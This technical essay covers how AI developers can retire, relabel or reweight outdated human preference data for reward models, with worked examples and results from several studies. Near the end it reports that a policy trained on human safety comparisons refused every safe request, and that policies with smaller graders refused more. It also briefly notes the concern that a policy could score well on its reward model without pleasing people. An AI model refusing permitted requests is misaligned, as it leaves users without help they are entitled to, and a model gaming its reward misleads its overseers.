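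The same route helps on topic B. The reward model learned from the old pairs that raters prefer refusals, so it keeps selecting refusals for the policy to imitate, even though no DPO pair contains one.

### Do pairs from the current model train it better?

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" data comes from the policy being trained. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. He considers such data important but says the need for it is not well documented.

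Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested it on three open models. They trained each with DPO for two rounds, using either static pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs of the model's own responses. One reward model, PairRM, labeled all the pairs, so only the source of the responses differed. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

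| Pairs used | Llama 3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

The Llama 3 results fit Meta's reasoning. A second round on static pairs raised the model's score by 0.1 points, while a round on its own responses raised it by 12.8. Phi-2, Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia at 6.9 billion did better on static pairs throughout. Zephyr did best when trained on static pairs first and then on its own responses alone, since static pairs helped it most in the first round and did little in the second.

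Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak policy seldom writes a good response, so comparing two of its own responses teaches it little about what raters want, and it gains more from varied responses by other models. Once it has learned the basic preferences, the quality of the responses matters more than their variety.

They tested the second claim by training Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama 3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. In the second round, these pairs raised Zephyr's score by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for static pairs and 12.5 for pairs of its own responses. More than half of the advantage of Zephyr's own pairs over static pairs therefore did not depend on Zephyr having written the responses. A developer deciding whether to retire a batch from DPO should compare the quality of its responses with that of the current policy's,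 because the batch's age is only a rough guide to this.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to check whether to keep training on stored pairs. For each prompt, a reward model compares two responses from the current policy with two from the stored pairs, and the developer keeps using the stored pairs if their responses win more often. The check picked the better kind of pair from eight of nine starting points across the three models. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its new responses won 58% of the comparisons, but the stored pairs still improved it more.

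The check takes few resources, but it depends on an up-to-date reward model. On topic A, a reward model trained on the pooled labels would score the old cautious answers higher, so the check would support keeping them.

The experiment isolates covariate shift, so it provides no evidence about outdated labels. It may also overstate how much a developer would gain by retiring its own older batches. UltraFeedback's responses came from a mixture of other models, while a developer's older batches came from earlier versions of its current model and probably resemble the current policy more closely.

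### Old data or poor data?

Age and quality are easily confused in public datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, judges two early collections, HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, to be low in quality because the responses came from a few models that were weak by the standards of May 2025, crowd workers or volunteers labeled them with limited quality control, and the prompts were simple and not very diverse.

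Weak models and simple prompts cause covariate shift, and limited quality control causes label noise. Wang and colleagues do not claim that raters would judge these pairs differently now. If a careful rater chose the clearer of two weak answers, the label may still be right, and a reward model could learn from it even if DPO could not.

Their replacement has 40,476 pairs, with responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and three to five labels per pair. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark, roughly ten points above the best earlier models. This comparison does not isolate the effect of newer data, because the raters, prompts, number of labels and base model also differ.

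The newer datasets also have weaknesses that retiring data by age would miss. GPT-4 labeled the 2023 datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues point out that this limits their quality to GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86% on RewardBench, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses.

### How little is public

Few outsiders can check what developers do with their old batches. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and model-written labels in the latest models is also unknown. He thinks developers have likely spent millions of dollars on comparisons they did not use in their final models, so retirement may be common even though it is rarely reported.

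*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents the development of a family of Japanese models in unusual detail, but its published criteria for choosing data concern licenses, copyright and reproducibility, and include no rule about age. Meta's explanation for Llama 3 is more specific about age, but it dates from a time when DPO was the last step of training. Developers that rely more on reinforcement learning may divide their old data differently.

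### The rhyming regression

The regression Meta reported in Llama 2 came from leaving out responses the model had generated, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of retiring preference pairs.

Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4, it used only rejection sampling. It generated several answers to each prompt with the most recent model, kept the one its best reward model scored highest, and trained the next version on those answers. Up to V3, each version was trained only on answers from the model just before it.

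V3 was better overall, but testers found that it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poetry. From then on, Meta also included the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. Meta reports, without figures, that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem.

Meta writes that it started from the base model for each new version. If so, V3 started without what V2 had learned, and its training data probably contained fewer examples of the ability. A safeguard against overwriting, such as elastic weight consolidation, would therefore not have helped, and the ability could only have been carried forward through the data.

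Preference pairs rank responses instead of supplying examples to imitate. Retiring a batch of pairs about poetry would therefore not affect a model's ability to rhyme at first, but it would remove the evidence that raters prefer poems that rhyme. How much the model loses would depend on how well the remaining pairs generalize to poetry.

In a second case, Meta filtered Llama 3's coding data by quality. Earlier versions of the model graded each example for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hardest prompts. Meta fixed this by revising answers to those prompts until they passed the filter. In both cases, a rule that made sense on average unintentionally removed a particular kind of material.

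### What goes with the batch

In the running example, once the old batch is retired, 80% of the remaining pairs on topic A favor the direct answer, and no pairs on topic B remain. The reward model would still score responses on topic B, but based only on what it had learned from other data.

Rare topics can be missing from a new batch by chance. A topic that makes up one in 100 pairs has a 5% chance of being absent from a batch of 300, and a topic that makes up one in 300 has a 37% chance. Topic B made up one in eight of the old pairs, so chance cannot explain its absence, and the developer must have changed what it collects.

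This is especially likely with safety data, because developers often collect it deliberately. Meta told its safety raters to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a bad response. Once such a campaign ends, ordinary collection will produce such prompts less often.

Newer batches may also fail to replace old safety judgments that are still correct. In 18% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe; in the rest, both were safe or both were unsafe. As the model improves, it writes fewer unsafe responses, so raters get fewer chances to compare a safe response with an unsafe one. The old pairs may be the main evidence that keeps a reward model from scoring unsafe responses highly if the policy later drifts toward them.

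Retiring a batch can also remove a group of raters. HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs came from a different vendor than the rest, with raters chosen for their fluency. A developer who retired those pairs would lose the judgments of people who speak those languages. The remaining preferences would also be stronger on average, because the multilingual vendor's raters mostly gave mild preferences while the other vendor's raters tended to give strong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in training or easier prompts may explain this. A developer comparing label strength before and after retirement could mistake the change for drift.

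Finally, deleting a batch removes the record needed to detect drift, since a developer needs the original pairs and labels to check whether current raters judge them differently. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch of Llama 2's preference data as a test set. In the earlier repeat-test example, relabeling that many pairs would estimate the share of changed judgments to within about six percentage points, so a developer could keep a small sample of each batch and still measure drift.

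### How much drift justifies retirement?

For a single topic, it is possible to calculate when deleting the old labels beats keeping them at full weight. As before, n is the number of old labels, v the variance of one label and δ the change in the vote share, and m is the number of new labels. Pooling everything shifts the estimated share by nδ/(n + m), but gives it a sampling variance of only v/(n + m). Retirement removes the shift and raises the variance to v/m. The expected squared error is smaller after retirement if

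v/m < n²δ²/(n + m)² + v/(n + m), which simplifies to δ > √(v(1/n + 1/m)).

With v = 0.16, the thresholds are:

| Old labels | New labels | Retire if the vote share has moved by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | 2.8 points |
| 70 | 30 | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 18 points |
| 100 | 0 | no threshold |

Preferences on topic A shifted by 60 points, so the developer should retire its old labels. On topic B, the threshold for retirement grows without limit as the number of new labels approaches zero, because retiring the old labels would leave nothing to estimate from. The developer needs new labels on topic B before retirement can help, however much preferences may have changed.

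The expression on the right is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new vote shares, so the developer cannot reliably tell which side of the threshold a topic is on when it is close. But the two choices give nearly the same error there, and discounting does better than either.

### Retiring part of a batch

Because the threshold depends on the topic, a developer can retire some of a batch's pairs and keep the rest. For the running example, the options are:

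| What the developer does with the old batch | Topic A: labels for the direct answer | Topic B: pairs in training | Old labels left for a drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | 38% | 100 | 800 |
| Deletes all of it | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Archives all of it | 80% | 0 | 800 |
| Archives topic A, trains on topic B | 80% | 100 | 800 |

The last option gives the best result in every column, but it requires the developer to know which topics have changed. In a real network, where parameters are shared, the old pairs on topic A may also have taught the reward model things unrelated to caution, such as a preference for accurate or well-organized answers, and archiving the pairs removes those lessons too.

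Another option is to sort pairs by guideline version. If the developer records which rules applied to each pair, then when a rule changes they can retire only the pairs it applied to. This requires planning, since it is hard to tell from a label alone which rule decided it. It also misses changes that nobody wrote down. If raters' attitudes shift while the guidelines stay the same, every pair will still carry the current version number.

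A developer can use an archived batch as a test set after correcting its outdated labels. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a procedure for either withdrawing an outdated test completely or keeping its valid parts and correcting the rest. Updating the old test set this way would mean relabeling topic A and keeping the original labels for topic B.

Old public data can also provide a check from outside the current pipeline. Meta worried that Llama 2's policy might learn to score well on its reward model without giving responses people preferred, so it also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on varied public datasets. Meta saw no sign of the two models' scores diverging.

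### Withdrawal for consent or legal reasons

Even when a batch's labels are still accurate, a developer sometimes has to retire it because a rater or user has withdrawn consent, a license forbids its use, or it contains something it should not. Drift tests are irrelevant then, and the developer may not be allowed to keep the batch in an archive either.

In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues proposed a framework for withdrawing datasets from use. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) lists its elements:

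- the reasons for the withdrawal
- how the removal will happen, and how to reduce any harm it causes
- a way for people who use the data to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for access afterward, usually limited to research, legal or historical purposes
- a request that authors of later papers confirm they are not using a withdrawn version

For a preference batch, the second element would include collecting new pairs, before the deletion date, on topics that would otherwise disappear from the data. The fifth element would determine whether the developer may keep a sample for drift tests. If not, the developer might still be allowed to keep totals such as "90 of 100 labels favored refusal." These would preserve the old vote share, but without the pairs nobody could ask current raters the same question.

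*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers commonly keep using public datasets after they are withdrawn, including in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends that repositories give every changed file a new version number and keep a permanent page with the original description of the data and the reasons for its withdrawal.

Preference datasets are particularly hard to withdraw because developers build new ones out of old ones. Prompts from HH-RLHF reappear in later collections, and Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Deleting the original dataset doesn't remove those copies, nor does it undo the data's influence on any reward models already trained on it or any policies trained with those models.

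Liu and colleagues assign each dataset one of five levels of permission. The top three allow training of public models, with differing rights to redistribute the data or show it in search results. The fourth allows only internal experiments, and the fifth allows no use at all. They also exclude datasets made with GPT, Claude or Llama models, whose terms may restrict how others use the outputs, even when the dataset's own license is permissive. This policy would exclude UltraFeedback and Nectar because they contain GPT-4 labels.

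An exclusion of this kind need not mean losing the underlying material. Liu and colleagues wanted a collection of educational web pages that its makers had selected with the help of Llama 3's ratings. They had Qwen3, an openly licensed model, rate the same 450,000 pages Llama 3 had rated, using the same instructions. They then trained a new classifier on those ratings and used it to repeat the selection.

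## What does relabeling by current raters repair?

Relabeling replaces a batch's labels but keeps its prompts and responses, whereas retiring the batch discards all three. Relabeling therefore corrects concept shift without the developer needing to know whether new raters, new guidelines or new public attitudes caused it. It doesn't correct covariate shift, because the prompts and responses stay the same.

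### Hiding the old label

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the old pairs, which can be a whole batch, a topic or a sample.
2. The developer removes the old labels and dates, shuffles the order of the two responses, and mixes in some new pairs so that raters can't tell which ones are old.
3. Raters judge each pair under the current guidelines, with one or several raters per pair.
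4. The developer replaces the old label, averages it with the new one, or stores both.

Raters shouldn't see the old label because people tend to accept a choice they are shown, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed. If half the raters on topic A confirmed the old label, the new labels would favor the direct answer 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50% of the time, instead of 80%.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, hid the original labels from annotators and randomized the order. Annotators could mark a case as uncertain and could separately mark that no option was acceptable. Both choices are useful for old pairs, since new guidelines may rule out both responses. The annotators confirmed the original direction of 180 of 200 items and reversed 16. They confirmed all 93 unrevised items, so the exceptions all came from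 revised items. A developer should therefore relabel old responses in their original wording, because a flipped label may otherwise reflect the edit.

### Replace, average or store both

Suppose one current rater relabels each of the 700 old pairs on topic A and the 300 new labels stay as they are. The Bradley-Terry fit then depends on what the developer does with the old labels:

| Old labels on topic A | Labels for the direct answer | Score gap in its favor |
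|---|---|---|
| Kept, no relabeling | 38% | −0.49 |
| Replaced by the new ones | 80% | 1.39 |
| Averaged with the new ones | 59% | 0.36 |
| Stored as extra labels, all used in training | 55% | 0.21 |

An averaged label is 1 if both raters chose the direct answer, 0 if both chose the cautious one, and ½ if they differed. A label of ½ pulls the score gap toward zero, and 68% of the old pairs on topic A would get one. Training on both labels separately has the same effect but also doubles the weight of the old pairs, which pulls the result even closer to 50%.

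Averaging old and new labels is the right choice if raters' judgments haven't changed. If current raters still prefer refusals 90% of the time on topic B, combining the labels gives 200 votes and reduces the standard error of the estimated share from 3.0 to 2.1 points. If they now prefer refusals only 60% of the time, replacing the old labels gives the correct share, while averaging gives 75%. A developer should therefore store both sets of labels with their dates and guideline versions, and decide for each topic whether to train on the old ones.

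Collecting several new labels per pair raises another question, which is how to combine them. If three raters judge each pair on topic A and the developer keeps only the majority choice, the direct answer wins

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of the time.

The fitted gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15, so the reward model overstates the raters' preference. Training on all three votes, each weighted one third, keeps the share at 80%.

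### What a new label cannot change

Suppose the current policy writes direct answers with a one-line warning, which no old response has. Relabeling the old responses shows that raters prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, but not whether they want the warning. To find out, the developer needs new responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cleaned public preference data to train reward models. They first tried generating new responses to the collected prompts, but this didn't scale within their budget, so they relabeled the existing pairs instead.

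Current raters also disagree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement in two datasets with several labels per pair and found a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Liu and colleagues had people relabel pairs from their own verified set without help from language models, the new labels matched the verified ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Relabeling could therefore change a fifth to a quarter of labels even if preferences haven't drifted, although some of that gap comes from the lack of language models. Hiring more careful raters may not help much, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* concludes that inconsistency is routine for typical annotators, not just a few unreliable ones.

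Relabeling can also make biases more uniform. An archive collected over many months includes labels from raters working under varied conditions, while a relabeling project may have one pool relabel the whole archive in a few weeks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who rotate between moderating harmful content and ranking responses could carry strain from one task into the other. They have not tested this, but if it happens, every relabeled pair could be biased in the same direction. Spreading the work over more weeks and more than one rater pool would reduce that risk.

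The annotators' instructions and tools matter too. Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. The average score on several benchmarks was 71.0 before any of this data was added.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
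| Also a model-written description of the task, the desired qualities and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Scores for the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, so the first gain could be due to chance. The benchmarks measure general label quality and don't test whether the labels follow a change in preferences. Still, a developer who shows raters only the old pairs, without guidelines, may pay for relabeling and get little from it.

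### What 800 labels cost

Relabeling the whole old batch in the running example takes 700 labels on topic A and 100 on topic B. It restores topic A to 80% for the direct answer and either confirms or revises the preference for refusals on topic B.

Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Their team of fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some unpaid authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those rates, 800 labels would cost $80 to $560 and take about two working days. Relabeling the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost $140,000 to $980,000 and take the same team about 9 to 13 years.

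To save effort, Liu and colleagues labeled objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded pairs an annotator couldn't decide on. This approach is reasonable for cleaning data but poorly suited to correcting drift, because new guidelines and attitudes probably change judgments more on subjective questions, such as how cautious an answer should be, than on whether a piece of code runs.

### Relabel an old pair or label a new one?

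The money spent on relabeling old pairs could instead buy labels on new ones. Research on this choice started with ordinary classification, where each example has one correct label that annotators sometimes get wrong.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, compared giving each example one label with asking up to three, five or seven workers and stopping once one answer had a majority. With workers who are 75% accurate, the best-of-three version raises the accuracy of each label to 84% but uses 2.4 labels per example on average. A budget of 500 labels then covers about 210 examples instead of 500. In their simulations, relabeling helped most under three conditions:

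- The classifier was flexible enough to memorize wrong labels. Decision trees gained from relabeling, while logistic regression on 50 features did better with more examples.
- Workers were moderately accurate. With nearly perfect workers there was nothing to correct, and with workers close to guessing, a few extra votes corrected little.
- The budget was small. With 75% accurate workers, single labels overtook relabeling at a budget of around 60,000.

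They also simulated workers on 12 real datasets. With 55% accurate workers and logistic regression, relabeling did better on five, all with at least 100 features. They considered relabeling clearly right for test sets from the start, because accurate labels matter more there than the number of examples. That applies to the old test sets a developer keeps from each batch.

For reward models, these conditions conflict. A neural network with billions of parameters can memorize wrong labels, which favors relabeling, but preference datasets often contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, which favors labeling new pairs.

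Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, let an algorithm make the choice one label at a time. Active learning usually picks the unlabeled example on which the classifier is least certain. If it can also pick labeled examples, it can keep choosing the same one near the classifier's decision boundary, because that example stays uncertain however many labels it has, even when one more label can't change the majority vote. Their alternative, impact sampling, retrains the classifier with each possible new label and picks the example that could change the most predictions.

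With simulated labels that were wrong 25% of the time, impact sampling beat the standard methods. With real human labels, it was clearly better at finding birthplaces in sentences but not significantly better at classifying galaxies. It took 26 seconds to choose each sentence, about as long as a person would need to label it. Retraining a large reward model twice for every candidate pair would take far too much computation.

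Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, use a cheaper score. For an example with existing labels and two possible answers, the score is

s = (w_M p_M + ½ w_A + Σ wⱼ pⱼ) / (w_M + w_A + Σ wⱼ),

where p_M is the classifier's probability for the current consensus answer, pⱼ is the probability implied by annotator j's label, w_M and wⱼ measure how far the classifier and each annotator can be trusted, and w_A is the average annotator's weight. The ½ keeps the score low for examples with few labels. For an unlabeled example, the annotator terms drop out. The examples with the lowest scores get the next labels, so old and new examples compete directly.

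Goh and Mueller tested when relabeling helps on a small dataset in which a classifier steers a robot using its sensor readings. The experiment started with 500 labeled and 1,500 unlabeled examples, and simulated annotators added 100 labels per round. Allowing relabeling was never worse than labeling only new examples, and its advantage grew with the share of wrong labels. They conclude that relabeling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. That threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one dataset with artificial errors and five runs per setting.

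The threshold also has a different meaning for preferences. All three studies assume a fixed true label, so a minority vote is an error to outvote. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the minority's share is part of what the model should learn. Suppose a developer spreads b labels over n pairs on a stable topic. If the true vote share varies between pairs with variance τ², and v is the average variance of a single label on a given pair, the variance of the topic's estimated share is

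τ²/n + v/b.

Only the first term depends on the number of pairs, n, and it shrinks as n grows. A label on a new pair is therefore at least as useful for estimating the share as a second label on an old pair, even when raters split 80–20 on the topic. Relabeling helps only if the model would otherwise memorize individual votes.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) improves the alternative use of the budget, collecting new comparisons. It chooses comparisons for a reward model by how much information each should add, balancing unfamiliar kinds of response against pairs with moderate score differences. In a Bradley-Terry model, a label's information about the score gap is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted share preferring one response. A pair on topic B, with a predicted share of 90%, offers only 0.09, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Unless the developer excludes old labels from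 the calculation, topic B would look well covered and uninformative, although it has no current labels.

### How drift changes the choice

Methods that combine votes have to leave out labels from before raters' judgments changed, because those labels reflect the earlier judgments. If a developer collects two new labels for each old pair on topic A and takes the majority of all three, the direct answer wins only 70% of the time, because the old label usually favors the cautious answer. With a single new label alone, the direct answer wins 80% of the time.

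The value of relabeling depends on what would otherwise happen to the old labels. The table shows the expected share of topic A's labels that favor the direct answer after the developer buys more labels on the topic.

| Labels bought | Relabel random old pairs, keep the other old labels | Label new pairs, keep all old labels | Retire the old labels first, then buy either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 38% | 80% |
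| 200 | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| 400 | 62% | 50% | 80% |
| 700 | 80% | 55% | 80% |

If the old labels would otherwise stay in training, relabeling one old pair has the same effect as adding two new labels, since it removes an outdated vote and adds a current one. The direct answer catches up after 200 relabeled pairs or 400 new ones.

If the developer retires the old labels, that advantage disappears because the share is right immediately. Further labels of either kind only make it more precise, and 700 of them cut the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.3. New pairs are then the better choice because they also contain the current model's responses. For topic A, where the reversal is known and recent labels exist, relabeling all 700 old pairs is poor value.

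Relabeling is more worthwhile on topic B because the 100 old pairs already exist, while new pairs would require the developer to find more prompts of a rare kind and generate responses. Relabeling also makes sense if old responses contain mistakes that current models seldom make but that a reward model still has to recognize.

Relabeling is least efficient when drift is partial. If preferences have reversed on 20% of the pairs in an archive and nobody knows which, a developer has to relabel an average of five random pairs to find each reversed one. This is why a developer would try to select the pairs most likely to have reversed.

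### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, select pairs for human labeling with a reward model. Their method starts with unlabeled pairs and a general-purpose language model that labels them all. (Using a language model to relabel an archive is a separate remedy.) It then repeats a cycle:

1. The developer trains a reward model on the current labels.
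2. The developer ranks every pair by the score of its labeled winner minus the score of its loser. A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and a negative gap means that it disagrees.
3. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking. The developer flips the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, on the assumption that they are wrong.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on the labels with which the previous model strongly agreed.

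Xu and colleagues ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, with GPT-4o as the first labeler.

| Dataset | GPT-4o labels only | With selected human labels | Human labels used, share of full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs) | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6% |
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts (93,000 pairs) | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7% |

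Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels also had higher win rates over a common starting model than policies trained on the full set of human labels (58.1% versus 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and 62.3% versus 60.2% on TL;DR).

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the existing datasets, with no new labeling, and Xu and colleagues had altered them beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many errors, and DPO did work better on the flipped labels. But the flipping also made the "correct" labels easy for a reward model to learn, which favors a method that uses a reward model to find mistakes.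 The accuracy figures would probably be lower with new labels from real raters.

This flipping would do even more harm to the pooled labels on topic A than a noise filter would, because it would turn the 240 new votes for the direct answer into votes for the cautious one instead of just deleting them.

### Confident but outdated labels

The method depends on the reward model disagreeing with wrong labels. The reward model doesn't disagree with an outdated label if it was trained on other labels of the same age. A model trained on the old batch scores the cautious answer 1.39 higher on topic A and the refusal 2.20 higher on topic B. It therefore agrees with the 560 labels for the cautious answer and the 90 for refusal, and disagrees with the 140 for the direct answer and the 10 against refusal.

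Suppose the developer can afford 150 labels and uses them on those disagreements. On topic A, current raters keep the direct answer on 112 of the 140 pairs and switch the other 28 to the cautious one. The share of the old batch favoring the direct answer falls from 20% to 16%, which moves it further from current preferences. On topic B, if preferences haven't changed, nine of the ten labels flip, and support for refusals rises from 90% to 99%, which overstates it. Spreading the same 150 labels at random over the batch would raise topic A's share to 31% and leave topic B at 90% on average.

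ActiveLab has the same weakness. With equal weights, a classifier that gives the cautious answer 62% (as the pooled model does), and annotators who match the consensus 80% of the time, a pair labeled "cautious" scores 0.64 and one labeled "direct" scores 0.56. ActiveLab relabels low-scoring pairs first, so the direct labels, most of them new, would be relabeled before the outdated ones. Picking the pairs with score gaps closest to zero isn't reliable either, because any topic on which the old raters were evenly split would come before topic A.

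Xu and colleagues include one check that could catch the problem. They ask people to label a sample, under 0.1% of the data, from the pairs whose labels the reward model agrees with most strongly. They treat low agreement between the new and original labels as a sign that the first labeler misunderstood the task. On HH-RLHF the sample is at most about 160 pairs, so a topic that makes up 1% of the data would contribute one or two. To detect a reversal on a single topic, the developer would have to draw a separate sample from each topic.

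On topic A, a reward model trained only on the new batch would disagree with the 560 old labels that favor the cautious answer, which are the right ones to relabel. Relabeling them would bring the old batch to 84% for the direct answer, slightly above the true 80%, because nobody would recheck the 140 labels that already favored it.

Liu and colleagues find the reward model's mistakes by testing it on newly verified human labels rather than relying on its own confidence. For each mistake, they search the unverified archive for up to eight similar pairs. A language model labels these pairs, but a developer could send them to people instead. On topic A, a model trained on the old batch would get 80% of current labels wrong, so the search would return many more pairs on that topic.

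Both approaches need some current labels on a topic before they can find anything there. Topic B has none, so the developer would have to choose its pairs deliberately. Relabeling all 100 would cost $10 to $70 at the rates Liu and colleagues report.

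## Can a model relabel old pairs when guidelines change?

A language model can relabel archives that are far too large for people. The annotators in Liu and colleagues' Skywork project would need more than 250 years to label 40 million pairs. A model also doesn't need current human labels on a topic if the new guidelines cover it, so it could relabel topic B of the running example. But its labels reflect its own reading of the guidelines and may differ from those current raters would choose.

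### Storing rules instead of labels

Mu and colleagues note that when guidelines change, developers often have to relabel old safety data or collect new data, which is slow and expensive. Vague instructions can cause the same problem. In one of their experiments, some annotators favored responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions.

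Their method, Rule-Based Rewards, stores the rules themselves and has a language model apply them during reinforcement learning. The developer first writes a policy that defines which requests are unsafe and what the chatbot should do with each kind: refuse briefly, refuse with more care (for example, when someone mentions self-harm), or comply. The method then has four steps:

1. The developer breaks the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request".
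2. The developer writes rules that rank combinations of propositions. If the chatbot should refuse, a short, polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response with the forbidden content ranks lowest.
3. A grader, which is a language model prompted with the policy and some examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a given response.
4. A language model writes four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the developer uses them to fit a weight for each of the grader's outputs.

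The total reward is

r_total(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

Here r is an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, φᵢ are the grader's probabilities and wᵢ the fitted weights. There are 18 to 23 weights, depending on which kind of response the policy calls for. The fitting minimizes, over pairs of responses that the rules rank,

max(0, 1 + r_total(worse response) − r_total(better response)),

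which reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category seem to be enough.

The human labels are only for tuning the grader's prompts. The researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 responses, then revised the prompts by hand until the grader made few mistakes. Most of those labels should stay valid when the guidelines change, because whether a response contains an apology doesn't depend on whether the guidelines ask for one. A developer who reverses a rule can keep the labels, refit the weights and train the policy again. A rule about something new, such as a one-line warning, would need a new proposition and new hand labels.

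On topic A of the running example, the reward model trained on all the labels scores the direct answer 0.49 below the cautious one. Suppose the new rules rank the direct answer higher, and a single proposition separates the two. A weight of 1.49 on that proposition puts the direct answer ahead by 1. If the reward model had learned only from the old batch, the weight would need to be 2.39 for the same gap. The fitted rule therefore corrects the ranking however outdated the old reward model is, but the formula, rather than rater data, sets the size of the gap. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% support for the direct answer, even if raters' actual support is different.

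### What the rules improved

Mu and colleagues compared three policies. The first learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from human safety comparisons, and the third used the helpfulness reward plus the rules. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
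|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The rules' lead over human comparisons is well outside the sampling error, but their lead over the helpfulness-only policy is not. The second lead is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, where an automated check found no disallowed content in 96% of the rule-trained policy's responses and 69% of the helpfulness-only policy's.

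The human comparisons did badly largely because they captured only part of the annotators' detailed instructions, not because the annotators judged poorly. An earlier version of the policy trained on these comparisons refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in its training data included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model had too few examples showing that refusing a safe request was wrong. The team added low-ranked refusals, but the policy still refused too often. Applying rules directly during training avoids losing part of the instructions in this way.

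The experiment closest to a change in guidelines starts from a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Adding the rules to its scores raised the F1 score from 87.7 to 94.2 and the share of refusals in the ideal style from 0% to 75%, without relabeling any of the old data. These results come from an automated check that relies on the same propositions as the training. The experiments also use one fixed policy, so the claim that rules are easy to update is plausible but untested.

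### How good the grader has to be

The grader's accuracy on the 518 responses depended heavily on its size.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The largest grader is comparable in size to GPT-4, and the smallest does worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Errors also add up when a ranking depends on several propositions. If five have to be right and the errors are independent, the large grader gets all five right 72% of the time and the medium one 23% of the time. The real ranking tolerates more errors than this, because it uses probabilities and some errors don't change the order. Still, policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

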